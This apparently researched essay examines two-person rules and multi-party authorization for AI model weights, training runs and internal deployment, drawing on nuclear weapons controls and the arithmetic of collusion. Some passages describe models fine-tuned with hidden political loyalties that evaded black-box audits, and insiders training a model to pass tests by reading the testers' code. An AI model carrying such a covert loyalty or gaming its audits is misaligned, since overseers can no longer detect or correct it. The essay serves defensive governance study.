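# Two-Person Rules and Multi-Party Authorization for Frontier AI Model Weights, Training Runs and Internal Deployment

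## What the rule is, and what it would guard at an AI company

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in an act, so that neither can do it alone. Some bank vaults work this way. Two employees hold different keys, and the door opens only with both. A dishonest employee with one key can't open the vault without stealing the other key, tricking the person who holds it, or recruiting that person.

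Nuclear forces apply the same idea to weapons. The United States Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes the aim as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on one. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the rule by access instead, so that no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. The difference matters for anything that a person can copy, because five minutes alone with a file may be all someone needs.

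Multi-party authorization is the general form of the rule, in which an act goes ahead only if a set number of separate parties approve it. For example, a company might name five approvers and require approval from any three of them. This is called k-of-n approval (here k is 3 and n is 5). The person who asks for approval is the requester. NIST, the US standards agency, includes the two-person version in its security controls for computer systems as a way to reduce insider threats, and calls it "dual authorization". NIST cautions that approvers may come to collude, so organizations should consider rotating the duty. It also cautions that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response. For this reason, many such rules include an emergency override, which lets someone act without the usual approvals and normally leaves a log for later review.

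At an AI company, a two-person rule would guard models against covert misuse, in which insiders use, copy or alter a model for their own ends and hide it from those entitled to know. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the company's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. Insiders can pose a risk without bad intent. The official US definition of insider risk, which appears in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an engineer tricked into running the wrong command.

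### Weights, training runs and internal deployment

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run or alter the model, and the company that built it cannot get the copy back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes weights as "critical numerical parameters" whose theft could let people use its models without the company's protections.

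A training run is the computation that creates or changes those numbers. The largest, pre-training, builds a model from an enormous amount of data and is very expensive. Developers then do much smaller runs, called fine-tuning, which continue the training on selected examples to change how the model behaves.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release and with fewer restrictions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, and the public first heard of it on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters that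 public versions have.

### Why a small group of insiders worries people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies AI strategy. They observe that seizing power has always required many helpers. Soldiers have to follow the orders and officials have to carry out the policies, and any of them can refuse or tell someone. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace these helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this would make a coup easier.

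One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. In their illustration, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. Although nobody has hidden anything, the system will carry out unethical but legal instructions, possibly including one to tamper with the next model.

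The tampering they have in mind is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users or its institution while covertly advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, until copies were working in governments and armies.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people might keep for themselves the strongest AI abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. An executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find that hard to block. The dangers can also reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI workers can install the secret loyalties, and people with exclusive access to the best models can hide those loyalties from auditors who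 have weaker models.

The authors wrote in April 2025 that all of this required AI far beyond what existed then. They also thought that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult at the time, partly because it took so much technical work that somebody would notice. That obstacle has shrunk, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) now do more of the work and fewer people see it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26%.

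There are good reasons to doubt that a company's leaders could carry out a coup, and Davidson gave several in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. If anyone keeps the old weights, a new test could expose a secret loyalty five years later. Armies would probably run hundreds of specialized systems, not copies of one model, and their contractors would check the designs. The host, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who can build a model that hides its loyalties ought to wonder whom it really serves. Davidson replied that the company could hold back tests that the model had never learned to beat, but he granted that the worry might stop a plotter from rushing the model into military use. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, which is best read as "too likely to ignore". He called the number "very made up" and based it on two uncertain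 steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%.

The case for approval rules does not depend on that number, because an employee who sells a copy of the weights or uses an unreleased model against a private target does serious damage without overthrowing a government.

### The acts an approver would have to catch

An approver can refuse only what somebody has to ask for. If a rule is to stop covert misuse, each danger has to pass through some identifiable act on the way. Delaney and colleagues write that insiders may misuse, exfiltrate (copy out) or maliciously modify internal models, and their list translates fairly directly:

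| Act to guard | What an insider might do | Danger it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or altering weights | Take a copy outside the company, or replace the approved version with a doctored one | Exclusive access; secret loyalties |
| Starting or changing a training run | Add planted examples, or an extra stage that nobody reports | Secret loyalties; AI workers loyal to one leader |
| Running a model internally without its usual limits | Use a helpful-only version, or switch off the monitoring | Exclusive access, and through it the other two |

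Copying and altering weights call for different protection, because copying requires only read permission while altering requires write permission. A company that prevented all theft could still run a model that someone had altered. Davidson told AXRP that much of the security work on AI concentrates on theft and that unauthorized edits deserve more attention than they get.

Training runs matter because tests on the finished model may come too late. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned open models of three sizes to encourage violence and other extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did so about 70% of the time under those conditions, and almost never with a different politician or without the extreme views. The researchers then tested five auditing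 techniques that probe a model only through its inputs and outputs. The detection rate was 0%, even when the auditor knew which kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Knowing the politician's identity helped, but no technique exceeded 17%. An AI monitor that read the training data did pick out planted examples, even when they made up only about 3% of the mix, though less precisely than at higher shares.

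These were small models by current standards, and auditors who can inspect a model's internals may do better. Still, the result favours having an approver see the data before the run over having one test the model afterwards. It also shows why it is hard to decide which runs the rule should cover. Pistillo and colleagues include "a costly pre-training run" among the decisions that call for authorization. Lamerton and Roger's runs don't fit that description, and Forethought notes that technical staff fine-tune models all the time in ordinary research. A rule that covered only big runs would miss a cheap run that plants a loyalty or strips out the safety training, but covering every run could produce so many requests that approvers stop reading them.

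Requests to use an unrestricted model are easier to spot but harder to judge. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to participants in a virology trial to measure how much dangerous help it could provide. A malicious requester could cite the same legitimate purpose. The openly loyal AI workforce may be the hardest danger to catch at this stage, because "follow management's instructions" looks normal in a training plan.

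### One insider, several, or the person in charge

Under a two-person rule, an engineer who wants to copy the weights in order to sell them has to make a request that a colleague will see. *Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guidance for state agencies, explains that dividing a task this way forces a wrongdoer to collude with at least one other user. The second person also tends to catch honest mistakes. The rule is best suited to stopping a lone insider, and a hacker who has taken over one employee's account is in much the same position.

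Several insiders working together can supply their own approvals. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that the ideal coalition for planting a secret loyalty would combine the team that shapes a model's final behaviour with the team that is supposed to detect tampering. He added that the first team might not need the second, because if it can read the testers' code, it can train the model to pass the tests. Adding approvers makes a plot harder to assemble only to the extent that they check different things and would not all approve for the same reason.

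A two-person rule that reliably stops a lone engineer may do nothing to stop a leader who controls the approvers. A chief executive can tell one engineer to start a training run and another to approve it. This does not require a conspiracy, because both engineers may think the order is proper. The log will show two names, as the rule requires. If the second engineer refuses, the chief executive can pick someone else or change the rule.

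Forethought regards this as the most significant threat, because senior executives might already have the permissions they need or might simply demand them. Davidson said in the interview that AI company chief executives face few effective checks in practice. Pistillo and colleagues report that the consequential go/no-go decisions still rest with senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, so some of the people the rule would most need to restrain also give the approvals.

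The third case calls for an independent approver, someone whom neither the requester nor the requester's superiors can choose, order, dismiss or reward. The permissive action link used in nuclear forces is a partial counterpart. It is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which another party may hold. A second person who isn't independent is still useful as a witness. Davidson thought that if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the request would backfire. But as AI agents take over the work, fewer people witness it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them.

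### Anthropic's proposal of 2023

The call to bring such rules into AI security goes back to July 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued for "two-party control" over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It named the design multi-party authorization and cited as precedents vaults with two keys, review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance, and large technology companies that already worked this way. Under this design, nobody has standing access to the critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic thought that even young laboratories could manage this, and suggested that governments make it a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

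That earlier proposal reflected the concerns of its time. Anthropic wanted to protect models from theft and misuse, and it expected the approver to be a coworker who answers to the same management as the requester. The company later listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, and it described those controls as aimed primarily at "sophisticated non-state actors" trying to steal the weights.

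## Formal reasoning: how many approvers, and who chooses them

Suppose an engineer wants to steal a copy of a model's weights and needs one colleague's approval to access them. Nineteen colleagues can approve the request, and each has a 2% chance of knowingly helping, independently of the others. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities, but the arithmetic shows which features of a rule change the risk a lot and which hardly change it.

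### Assigned approvers and chosen approvers

If the company assigns an approver at random, the engineer gets a colluder 2% of the time. If the engineer picks the approver and already knows who would collude, one colluder anywhere in the group is enough. The chance that all 19 possible approvers are honest is 0.98^19, or about 68%, so the engineer finds a willing approver about 32% of the time. That is about sixteen times the risk under random assignment, even though the staff are the same and the log still shows two names.

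Few people know their colleagues that well. An engineer who doesn't must approach them one at a time, and an honest colleague may report the approach. If honest colleagues report half the time, each approach has a 2% chance of success and a 49% chance of being reported. In the remaining 49% of cases, the engineer tries someone else. The total chance of success is 0.02 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …), or about 4%, and the engineer is reported the other 96% of the time.

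That protection depends heavily on the reporting rate. If honest colleagues report only one approach in ten, the engineer succeeds about 15% of the time. Reporting is probably rarest when the requester is the approver's boss, because the request may look like a proper order.

Random assignment also has weaknesses. An engineer who can see the approver's name, withdraw the request and draw again has an 18% chance of finding a colluder within ten draws. Whoever runs the draw can also rig it.

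A randomly chosen colleague may also not understand the request. The 2% covers only people who would knowingly help. If a well-disguised request fools an honest approver a quarter of the time, it gets through 26.5% of the time, almost always because the approver was fooled. It may therefore be better to draw approvers from a smaller group who know the work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, proposes something similar. At least one of the two people who authorize an operation on the weights must be a "custodian" from the highest of five clearance tiers. Stricter vetting should make each custodian less likely to collude, but if there are only a few, a requester can guess who will get the request.

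Field evidence on chosen reviewers comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system. According to a summary by 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programmes, each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution.

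Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment. The result is better evidence for making reviewers fully independent than for only assigning them at random.

### Why independence counts for more than numbers

If two randomly assigned approvers each have a 2% chance of colluding, the chance that both collude is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04% (one in 2,500), provided that nothing influences both at once. The low figure is a strong argument for adding people only if that condition holds.

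Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single order from above sways everyone. Write q for that chance, p for each approver's own chance of colluding, and n for the number of approvers who must all agree. The chance that the rule fails is then

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With two approvers this comes to 1.04%, about 26 times the earlier figure. A third approver lowers it only to 1.001%, and adding more can never lower it below 1%.

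Giving the second approver a different boss reduces the risk far more. If each approver has a separate 1% chance of receiving a persuasive order, each fails 2.98% of the time and both fail 0.09% of the time. This is less than a tenth of the previous risk, and the company doesn't have to hire anyone to achieve it.

Weapons engineers face the same problem with much smaller probabilities. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, states the requirement that the chance of accidental nuclear detonation under normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. No one can test a billion weapons, so confidence in that figure has to rest partly on showing that the safeguards fail independently. Brewer applies the idea of independence to human intent as well as to hardware.

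Safeguards that seem independent can fail together. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and fluid reservoirs. In July 1989, the tail engine of one DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut the lines of all three systems. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) uses the DC-10 as the classic example of a common cause of failure, since all three lines ran through one part of the fuselage. Two approvers in different departments could have a similar hidden connection. They might both hold shares that lose value if a launch is delayed, or both rely on the same engineer to explain what a training run does.

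Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes between failures that one component induces in another and failures that share an external cause. Both can happen to approvers, and they need different remedies. If the second person might approve because the first already has, the company can hide the first decision until both have answered. Hiding the decision would not help if both received the same order to approve, and that risk calls for separate chains of command.

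### What each rule costs in delay

Approvers are also sometimes unavailable. If each is unreachable 5% of the time, a rule that needs both of two approvers blocks 9.75% of valid requests. Adding a third approver and accepting any two reduces this to 0.7%, but it raises the chance that two approvers would collude from 0.04% to 0.12%, because a plotter has more people to recruit from.

| Rule | Valid requests blocked | Enough approvers collude | Same, with a 1% chance that one order sways everyone |
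|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 2% | 2.98% |
| 2-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.12% | 1.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 1.01% |

For most purposes, 2-of-3 looks like a good compromise. A 3-of-5 rule is better than either two-approver rule on both delay and collusion, but it takes a third person's time on every request. In the last column, however, the three rules that need more than one approver have nearly identical values, so a company worried about its own leadership gains almost nothing by switching between them.

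Unavailability can have common causes too. If there is a 1% chance that a holiday or a network failure makes all three approvers unavailable, the 2-of-3 rule blocks 1.7% of valid requests, more than twice as many as before. Having approvers in different time zones reduces this risk, and they may well have different managers.

A long list of approvers can again let the requester choose who approves. If any two of the 19 colleagues may approve, a requester who knows who would collude finds two colluders 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.04% when the company assigns the two. The list should therefore be short, or the company should assign a few names from it for each request. Notifying everyone who could have approved also helps, since an honest person who wasn't asked can still object.

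Delay matters for security as well as convenience. Norman describes a "dedicated worker" problem, in which the people most committed to their jobs defeat controls that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets or leaving difficult passwords where they can find them. An AI researcher who loses a night of computing because an approver is asleep has a similar incentive. Colleagues might begin to approve requests in advance or share an approver's credentials, which would let one person act alone even though the log lists two people. Because a 2-of-3 rule causes less delay, it could be safer than 2-of-2, despite its higher chance of collusion in the table.

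### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, some of which apply to approvals much more than others.

His first reason is that an added component can make all the others fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his illustration from aircraft design, in which 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each engine fails on one flight in ten. A plane that can fly on any one engine would then be lost on 10% of flights if it had one engine, 8.2% if it had two, and 11.5% if it had three. The third engine increases the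 risk of a violent failure by more than it reduces the risk of all the engines failing separately. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis in choosing two engines for the 777.

A disloyal guard is like the burning engine, and every new guard could be disloyal. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear sector.

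A disloyal guard has keys and perhaps a gun, but a disloyal approver can only say yes. If the rule requires everyone's consent, the others must still agree, so adding an approver can't by itself make collusion more likely to succeed. It can if the rule requires approval from only some of the listed approvers, as the 2-of-3 figures show, or if the job comes with access. A company that lets every approver open the weights to judge a request increases the number of people who can steal them. To judge a request for a copy, approvers need to see who is asking, why, and where the copy will go, which doesn't require access to the weights.

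Sagan's second reason, social shirking, applies here almost unchanged: people check less carefully when they believe someone else is checking. Norman suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 reviewers had missed the upside-down switches that apparently caused it. One crash isn't enough to confirm his suspicion, but an approver who sees a colleague's name already on a request has an obvious reason to check less carefully.

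How much damage shirking does depends on how fast attention falls. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, showed this in a reply to Sagan. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains that Sagan started with a single guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from everyone for each guard added. Bunn tried multiplying by 0.85 instead. If the "guards" are reviewers who must all approve, the two assumptions give these chances that at least one of them stops a bad request:

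| Reviewers | Subtract 15 points for each one added | Multiply by 0.85 for each one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In both columns, a second reviewer helps, but the columns differ on the third and differ completely on the sixth. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible, because many sites around the world use large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that the guards become useless, but he noted that there were no public data on the real shape of the curve. Sagan later described the exchange as largely theoretical. In a Stanford talk transcribed by the university's centre for international security (CISAC, 2017), he recalled that it had shown both of them how little good empirical work on insider threats existed. For approvers, experiments on pairs of checkers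 can address the question.

Bunn also noted that a small group may have too few people for a two-person rule, while a larger one can ensure that nobody does a critical job alone.

Sagan's remaining reason is that people who feel safer take more risks. His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second as a backup. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would stiffen the first seal. According to Sagan, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup, but the cold had stiffened both seals. Sagan's reading is disputed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts more weight on procedures that had taught NASA to accept growing risks. On either account, the managers treated the second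 seal as independent when the same cold could disable both.

An approval rule could encourage the same mistake. A company that trusts its approvers might let more staff request an unrestricted model, or relax the monitoring of what they do with it. The approvers might approve requests more readily because they think the monitoring will catch any abuse. Unlike shirking, this mistake can make things worse even if every approver is as careful as before, because the number of dangerous requests goes up.

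A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) gives some idea of how the three effects combine. In the simulation, managers hired guards whenever security seemed too low. Infiltration by disloyal guards made security fall as the force grew. Neither shirking nor extra risk-taking caused this reversal on its own, but shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltration, and extra risk-taking left the system more vulnerable to it.

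These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan never let a guard's effectiveness fall below 55%, so enough hiring could always make up for shirking. But the likelihood of infiltration rose twentyfold once the force was a fifth larger than the organization could supervise. When supervision grew along with the force, the reversal disappeared. It seems reasonable to apply that last result to AI companies, so a company that adds approvers should also add people who check what they approve, for example by sending the approvers fake requests that they should reject.

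### Separation of privilege and separation of duty

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists separation of privilege as one of eight design principles. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because separate people, programs or organizations can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The paper credits Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 how this applied to computers. Secret sharing, which splits one key into parts, is a mathematical way to enforce this principle.

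The principle protects against a single theft or a single deceived employee, but not against one deception that fools both key holders. Another item on their list, "least common mechanism", helps with that case. It means sharing as little machinery as possible between users. Two approvers who read the same automatically generated summary of a request share a mechanism, and anyone who can alter the summary can mislead both.

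Separation of duty divides a task into parts done by different people. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their 1987 comparison of commercial and military computer security. In a purchase, one employee places the order, another records that the goods arrived, and another authorizes the payment. The records have to match, so an employee who invents a purchase needs the others to falsify theirs. Clark and Wilson recognized that employees could collude, and suggested choosing the participants at random so that a planned collusion would work only if the colluders happened to be chosen together.

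A training run could work in much the same way. One person prepares the data, another starts the run, and a third checks that the finished weights came from the approved data and code. A second approver who signs off on a clean dataset can't know if someone later adds an extra training stage, but the person who compares the records afterwards might notice it.

Small technical teams can't always give each person one fixed role. A more flexible rule separates duties within each transaction. For example, a clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. This suits researchers who both make and approve requests. But it also lets two friends approve each other's requests indefinitely, which is another reason to assign approvers rather than let requesters choose them.

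None of these rules is stronger than the procedure for changing it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of determining whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. This requires checking O'Hara's current permissions, whether O'Hara can change who has permission, and whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to make that change.

If three of five approvers must agree before anyone copies the weights, but one administrator can edit the list of approvers, that administrator can appoint three people who will approve whatever the administrator wants, and so effectively authorize copying alone. An emergency override that one person can use also lets that person act alone, though someone reading the log could discover it afterward. Changes to the list therefore need at least as much independent approval as copying the weights.

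## How two-person control and coded locks work in nuclear forces

A two-person rule works only if the second person can recognize a bad request and nobody can act without them. US nuclear forces use training, physical layout and hardware to meet these conditions. They also put coded locks on many weapons, in case everyone near a weapon agrees to misuse it.

### Two people at the weapon

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, sets out the US two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Each needs a security clearance, certification under a reliability programme and knowledge of the task, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act. A guard who doesn't know what a part does can't serve as the second person while a technician replaces it, because the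 technician could fit the wrong part unnoticed.

Distance can also stop one person from doing two people's jobs. The Titan II missile, for example, would launch only if two people turned their keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

The rule has exceptions. The Department of Defense's 1996 safety manual requires two people for any operation with a weapon unless a specific safety rule permits otherwise, as for some flights on alert. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, in President and the Bomb's online archive, quotes the Air Force's exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of a weapon. This exception doesn't cover war-plan exercises.

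The 1996 manual also limits the number of people to the minimum each operation needs, which fits Sagan's warning that any additional guard could be the disloyal one.

Before anyone takes such a job, officials investigate the candidate's background, health, personnel records and qualifications. They also interview the candidate, who can disclose anything that might count against them. A certifying official then judges whether the candidate is reliable. According to the Department of Defense, evaluations continue for as long as the person has the job, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses it.

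Screening and the two-person rule aren't fully independent protections, because a careless or pressured certifying official could approve both members of a team.

### From an order to a launch

Missile crews also have to check that an order is genuine. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes the procedure for the Minuteman, a missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres, several miles from the silos, with two officers in each. A launch would go as follows:

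1. An order, called an Emergency Action Message, arrives over a secure line.
2. The officers open a safe that needs a key from each of them. It contains authentication codes, which they use to check the message.
3. They do what the message directs. Most likely it tells them only to make the missiles ready and wait, but it may tell them to unlock, arm or launch.
4. To launch, both officers turn their launch keys.
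5. A second centre in the squadron independently does the same, and the missile leaves within seconds. If no second centre joins in, the launch can still go ahead, but only after a delay of several hours.

The second crew's vote guards against two officers colluding. But if every launch needed two crews, an attack that destroyed four of the five centres would leave all 50 missiles unusable. A single crew can therefore launch after a delay of several hours, which presumably gives other people time to notice and intervene.

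The authentication codes protect honest officers from a forged order. Dishonest officers could skip the check, so stopping them requires withholding something they need to launch. The Department of Defense states that land-based missile crews can't launch without a code sent from outside after the president authorizes use. Missile submarines and strategic bombers need outside codes too. Elliott's 2005 account differs on submarines, saying that a crew could in theory conspire to launch without an outside code, although most of the crew would have to take part.

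### What the coded lock blocks

A permissive action link protects a weapon that someone has already reached. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) defines "use control" as preventing unauthorized use "given that access to the weapons has been gained". Stevens worked on US nuclear weapons as an engineer for three decades, mostly at Sandia, which developed the links. The National Security Archive (2022) obtained his history through a freedom of information request.

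The lock works as an open switch in the circuits that arm the warhead. The right code closes the switch, but that alone doesn't detonate the weapon. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, lists the conditions for a US warhead to detonate as "authorization, environment, intent". The lock's code supplies the authorization. Sensors check the environment, for example by detecting the weightlessness of a missile's flight. The officer in command has to show intent separately, by turning a key or entering another code.

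Early locks were fairly easy to defeat by guessing. This table combines the descriptions in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) with Elliott's:

| Type of link | Code | Limit on wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 4 digits | None |
| Category B | 4 digits; crews can enter it from some aircraft | Later versions lock after a few tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Locks after a few tries |
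| Category D | 6 digits, with several codes for different purposes | Locks after a few tries |
| Category F | 12 digits, with several codes for different purposes | Locks after a few tries |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each guess takes ten seconds. Someone with a stolen Category A weapon could then try every code in about 28 hours. A six-digit code would take up to 116 days, which is still feasible for a thief. If the lock allowed only five guesses, also an invented figure, the chance of success would be one in 2,000 with four digits and one in 200,000 with six. Elliott notes that even a lock with unlimited guesses would probably have stopped a rogue officer, who wouldn't have had enough time alone with the weapon.

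Two people usually hold different parts of the code, so the lock itself can enforce a two-person rule. Anderson explains in *Nuclear Command and Control* that a technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code, so using the same code everywhere would be dangerous. One solution was to give each small batch of weapons its own code. The designers then needed a way for a single message from the president to release many batch codes without letting anyone derive the master code from a batch code. US systems now use public-key cryptography to do this.

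### Making the lock hard to bypass

A thief might try to wire around the coded switch. Designers therefore bury the lock inside the weapon and cover it with a skin that detects tampering. On some weapons, an "active protection system" responds to an intrusion by automatically damaging or destroying critical parts. Others have a "command disablement system", which a person must activate. The Department of Defense notes that not every weapon has these features.

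Anderson adds that destroying the code always takes priority. The designers assume a hostile government might steal several bombs and sacrifice some of them, along with some of its technicians, to get one that works. If a thief could read the code in a wrecked bomb, that code might unlock another bomb from the same batch.

Designers wanted to ensure that even a thief with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate it without the code. Anderson quotes experts who believed the designers had succeeded. The details remain secret, so outsiders can't confirm this.

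Stevens describes how Sandia tested the early locks by having engineers act as attackers. The first coded switch was noisy, and people realized that the sound might reveal the code. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the US government, spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same division as the switch's inventor, wasn't satisfied, so he ran his own experiments and found a way to pick it.

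Stevens concluded that a tester's deep knowledge of the technology might matter more than independence. This is one case, and Kane was evidently willing to embarrass his own division, but it supports choosing approvers who know the work.

The tests covered only the hardware, not how people stored and distributed the codes. Stevens also found that manuals and training courses for the armed forces described the electrical circuits in such detail that they could have helped someone trying to misuse a weapon.

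### Allies, Congress and Kennedy's order

By 1960, the United States had placed nuclear weapons with several NATO allies. American law required the weapons to stay in American possession, and members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year to see how this worked in practice. According to an account that Anderson quotes, they found German or Turkish aircraft on the runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had come as an adviser, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

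Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, later called the arrangement "just a token custody on our part". The transcript of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) shows that he feared sabotage, espionage and "a Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers would seize the weapons.

Agnew had recently attended a briefing at Sandia about a coded switch meant to prevent accidents. After the trip, he realized that the same switch could keep a weapon locked until someone sent the code. Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961, and Stevens reports that some of them rejected locks altogether because they considered guards and other security measures sufficient.

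President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in May 1962. His memo, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four possible aims for the locks:

- stopping an individual "psychotic";
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle;
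- making weapons useless to anyone who seized them by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards had already partly achieved the first aim. He believed the available locks would stop a disturbed individual and deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. Making a seized weapon useless would require a way for it to destroy itself if someone bypassed the lock.

He also set out five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and cost $2.9 million. The largest covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces, and cost about $23 million. On June 6, Kennedy chose the largest, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), and asked for research on more advanced locks.

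The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, though Anderson presents it as a response to that crisis. Wiesner's memo lists the policy's aims by technical difficulty, so the fact that an unstable American officer comes first doesn't show that this danger was officials' main worry. Anderson argues that it was, and that officials nonetheless presented the policy to Congress as protection from foreigners. Kennedy's choice shows more clearly that he wanted the locks to restrain Americans as well as allies.

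That part of the plan met the most resistance. In September 1962, Holifield objected that the order went further than his committee had intended. He saw no need for locks on American ships, where they might cause delay. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed and warned that American forces could be "disarmed in effect" if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. His concern had some basis, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

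The armed services insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Stevens calls this a "subtle but critical reference" to the dispute between civilian and military interests. Unreliable batteries in the early equipment added to the resentment, and Stevens wrote decades later that some military people still felt it.

The government moved quickly at first, giving Project PAL, its programme to develop coded locks for nuclear weapons, the highest national priority in March 1963 (President and the Bomb, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). But in August, the Defense Department put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility report (Rizzuto, *Permissive link for Minuteman*). Twenty years after development began, about half of the American warheads in Europe still used simple four-digit locks.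 According to some accounts, the Air Force kept the Minuteman code at eight zeros until 1977.

### "Always" and "never"

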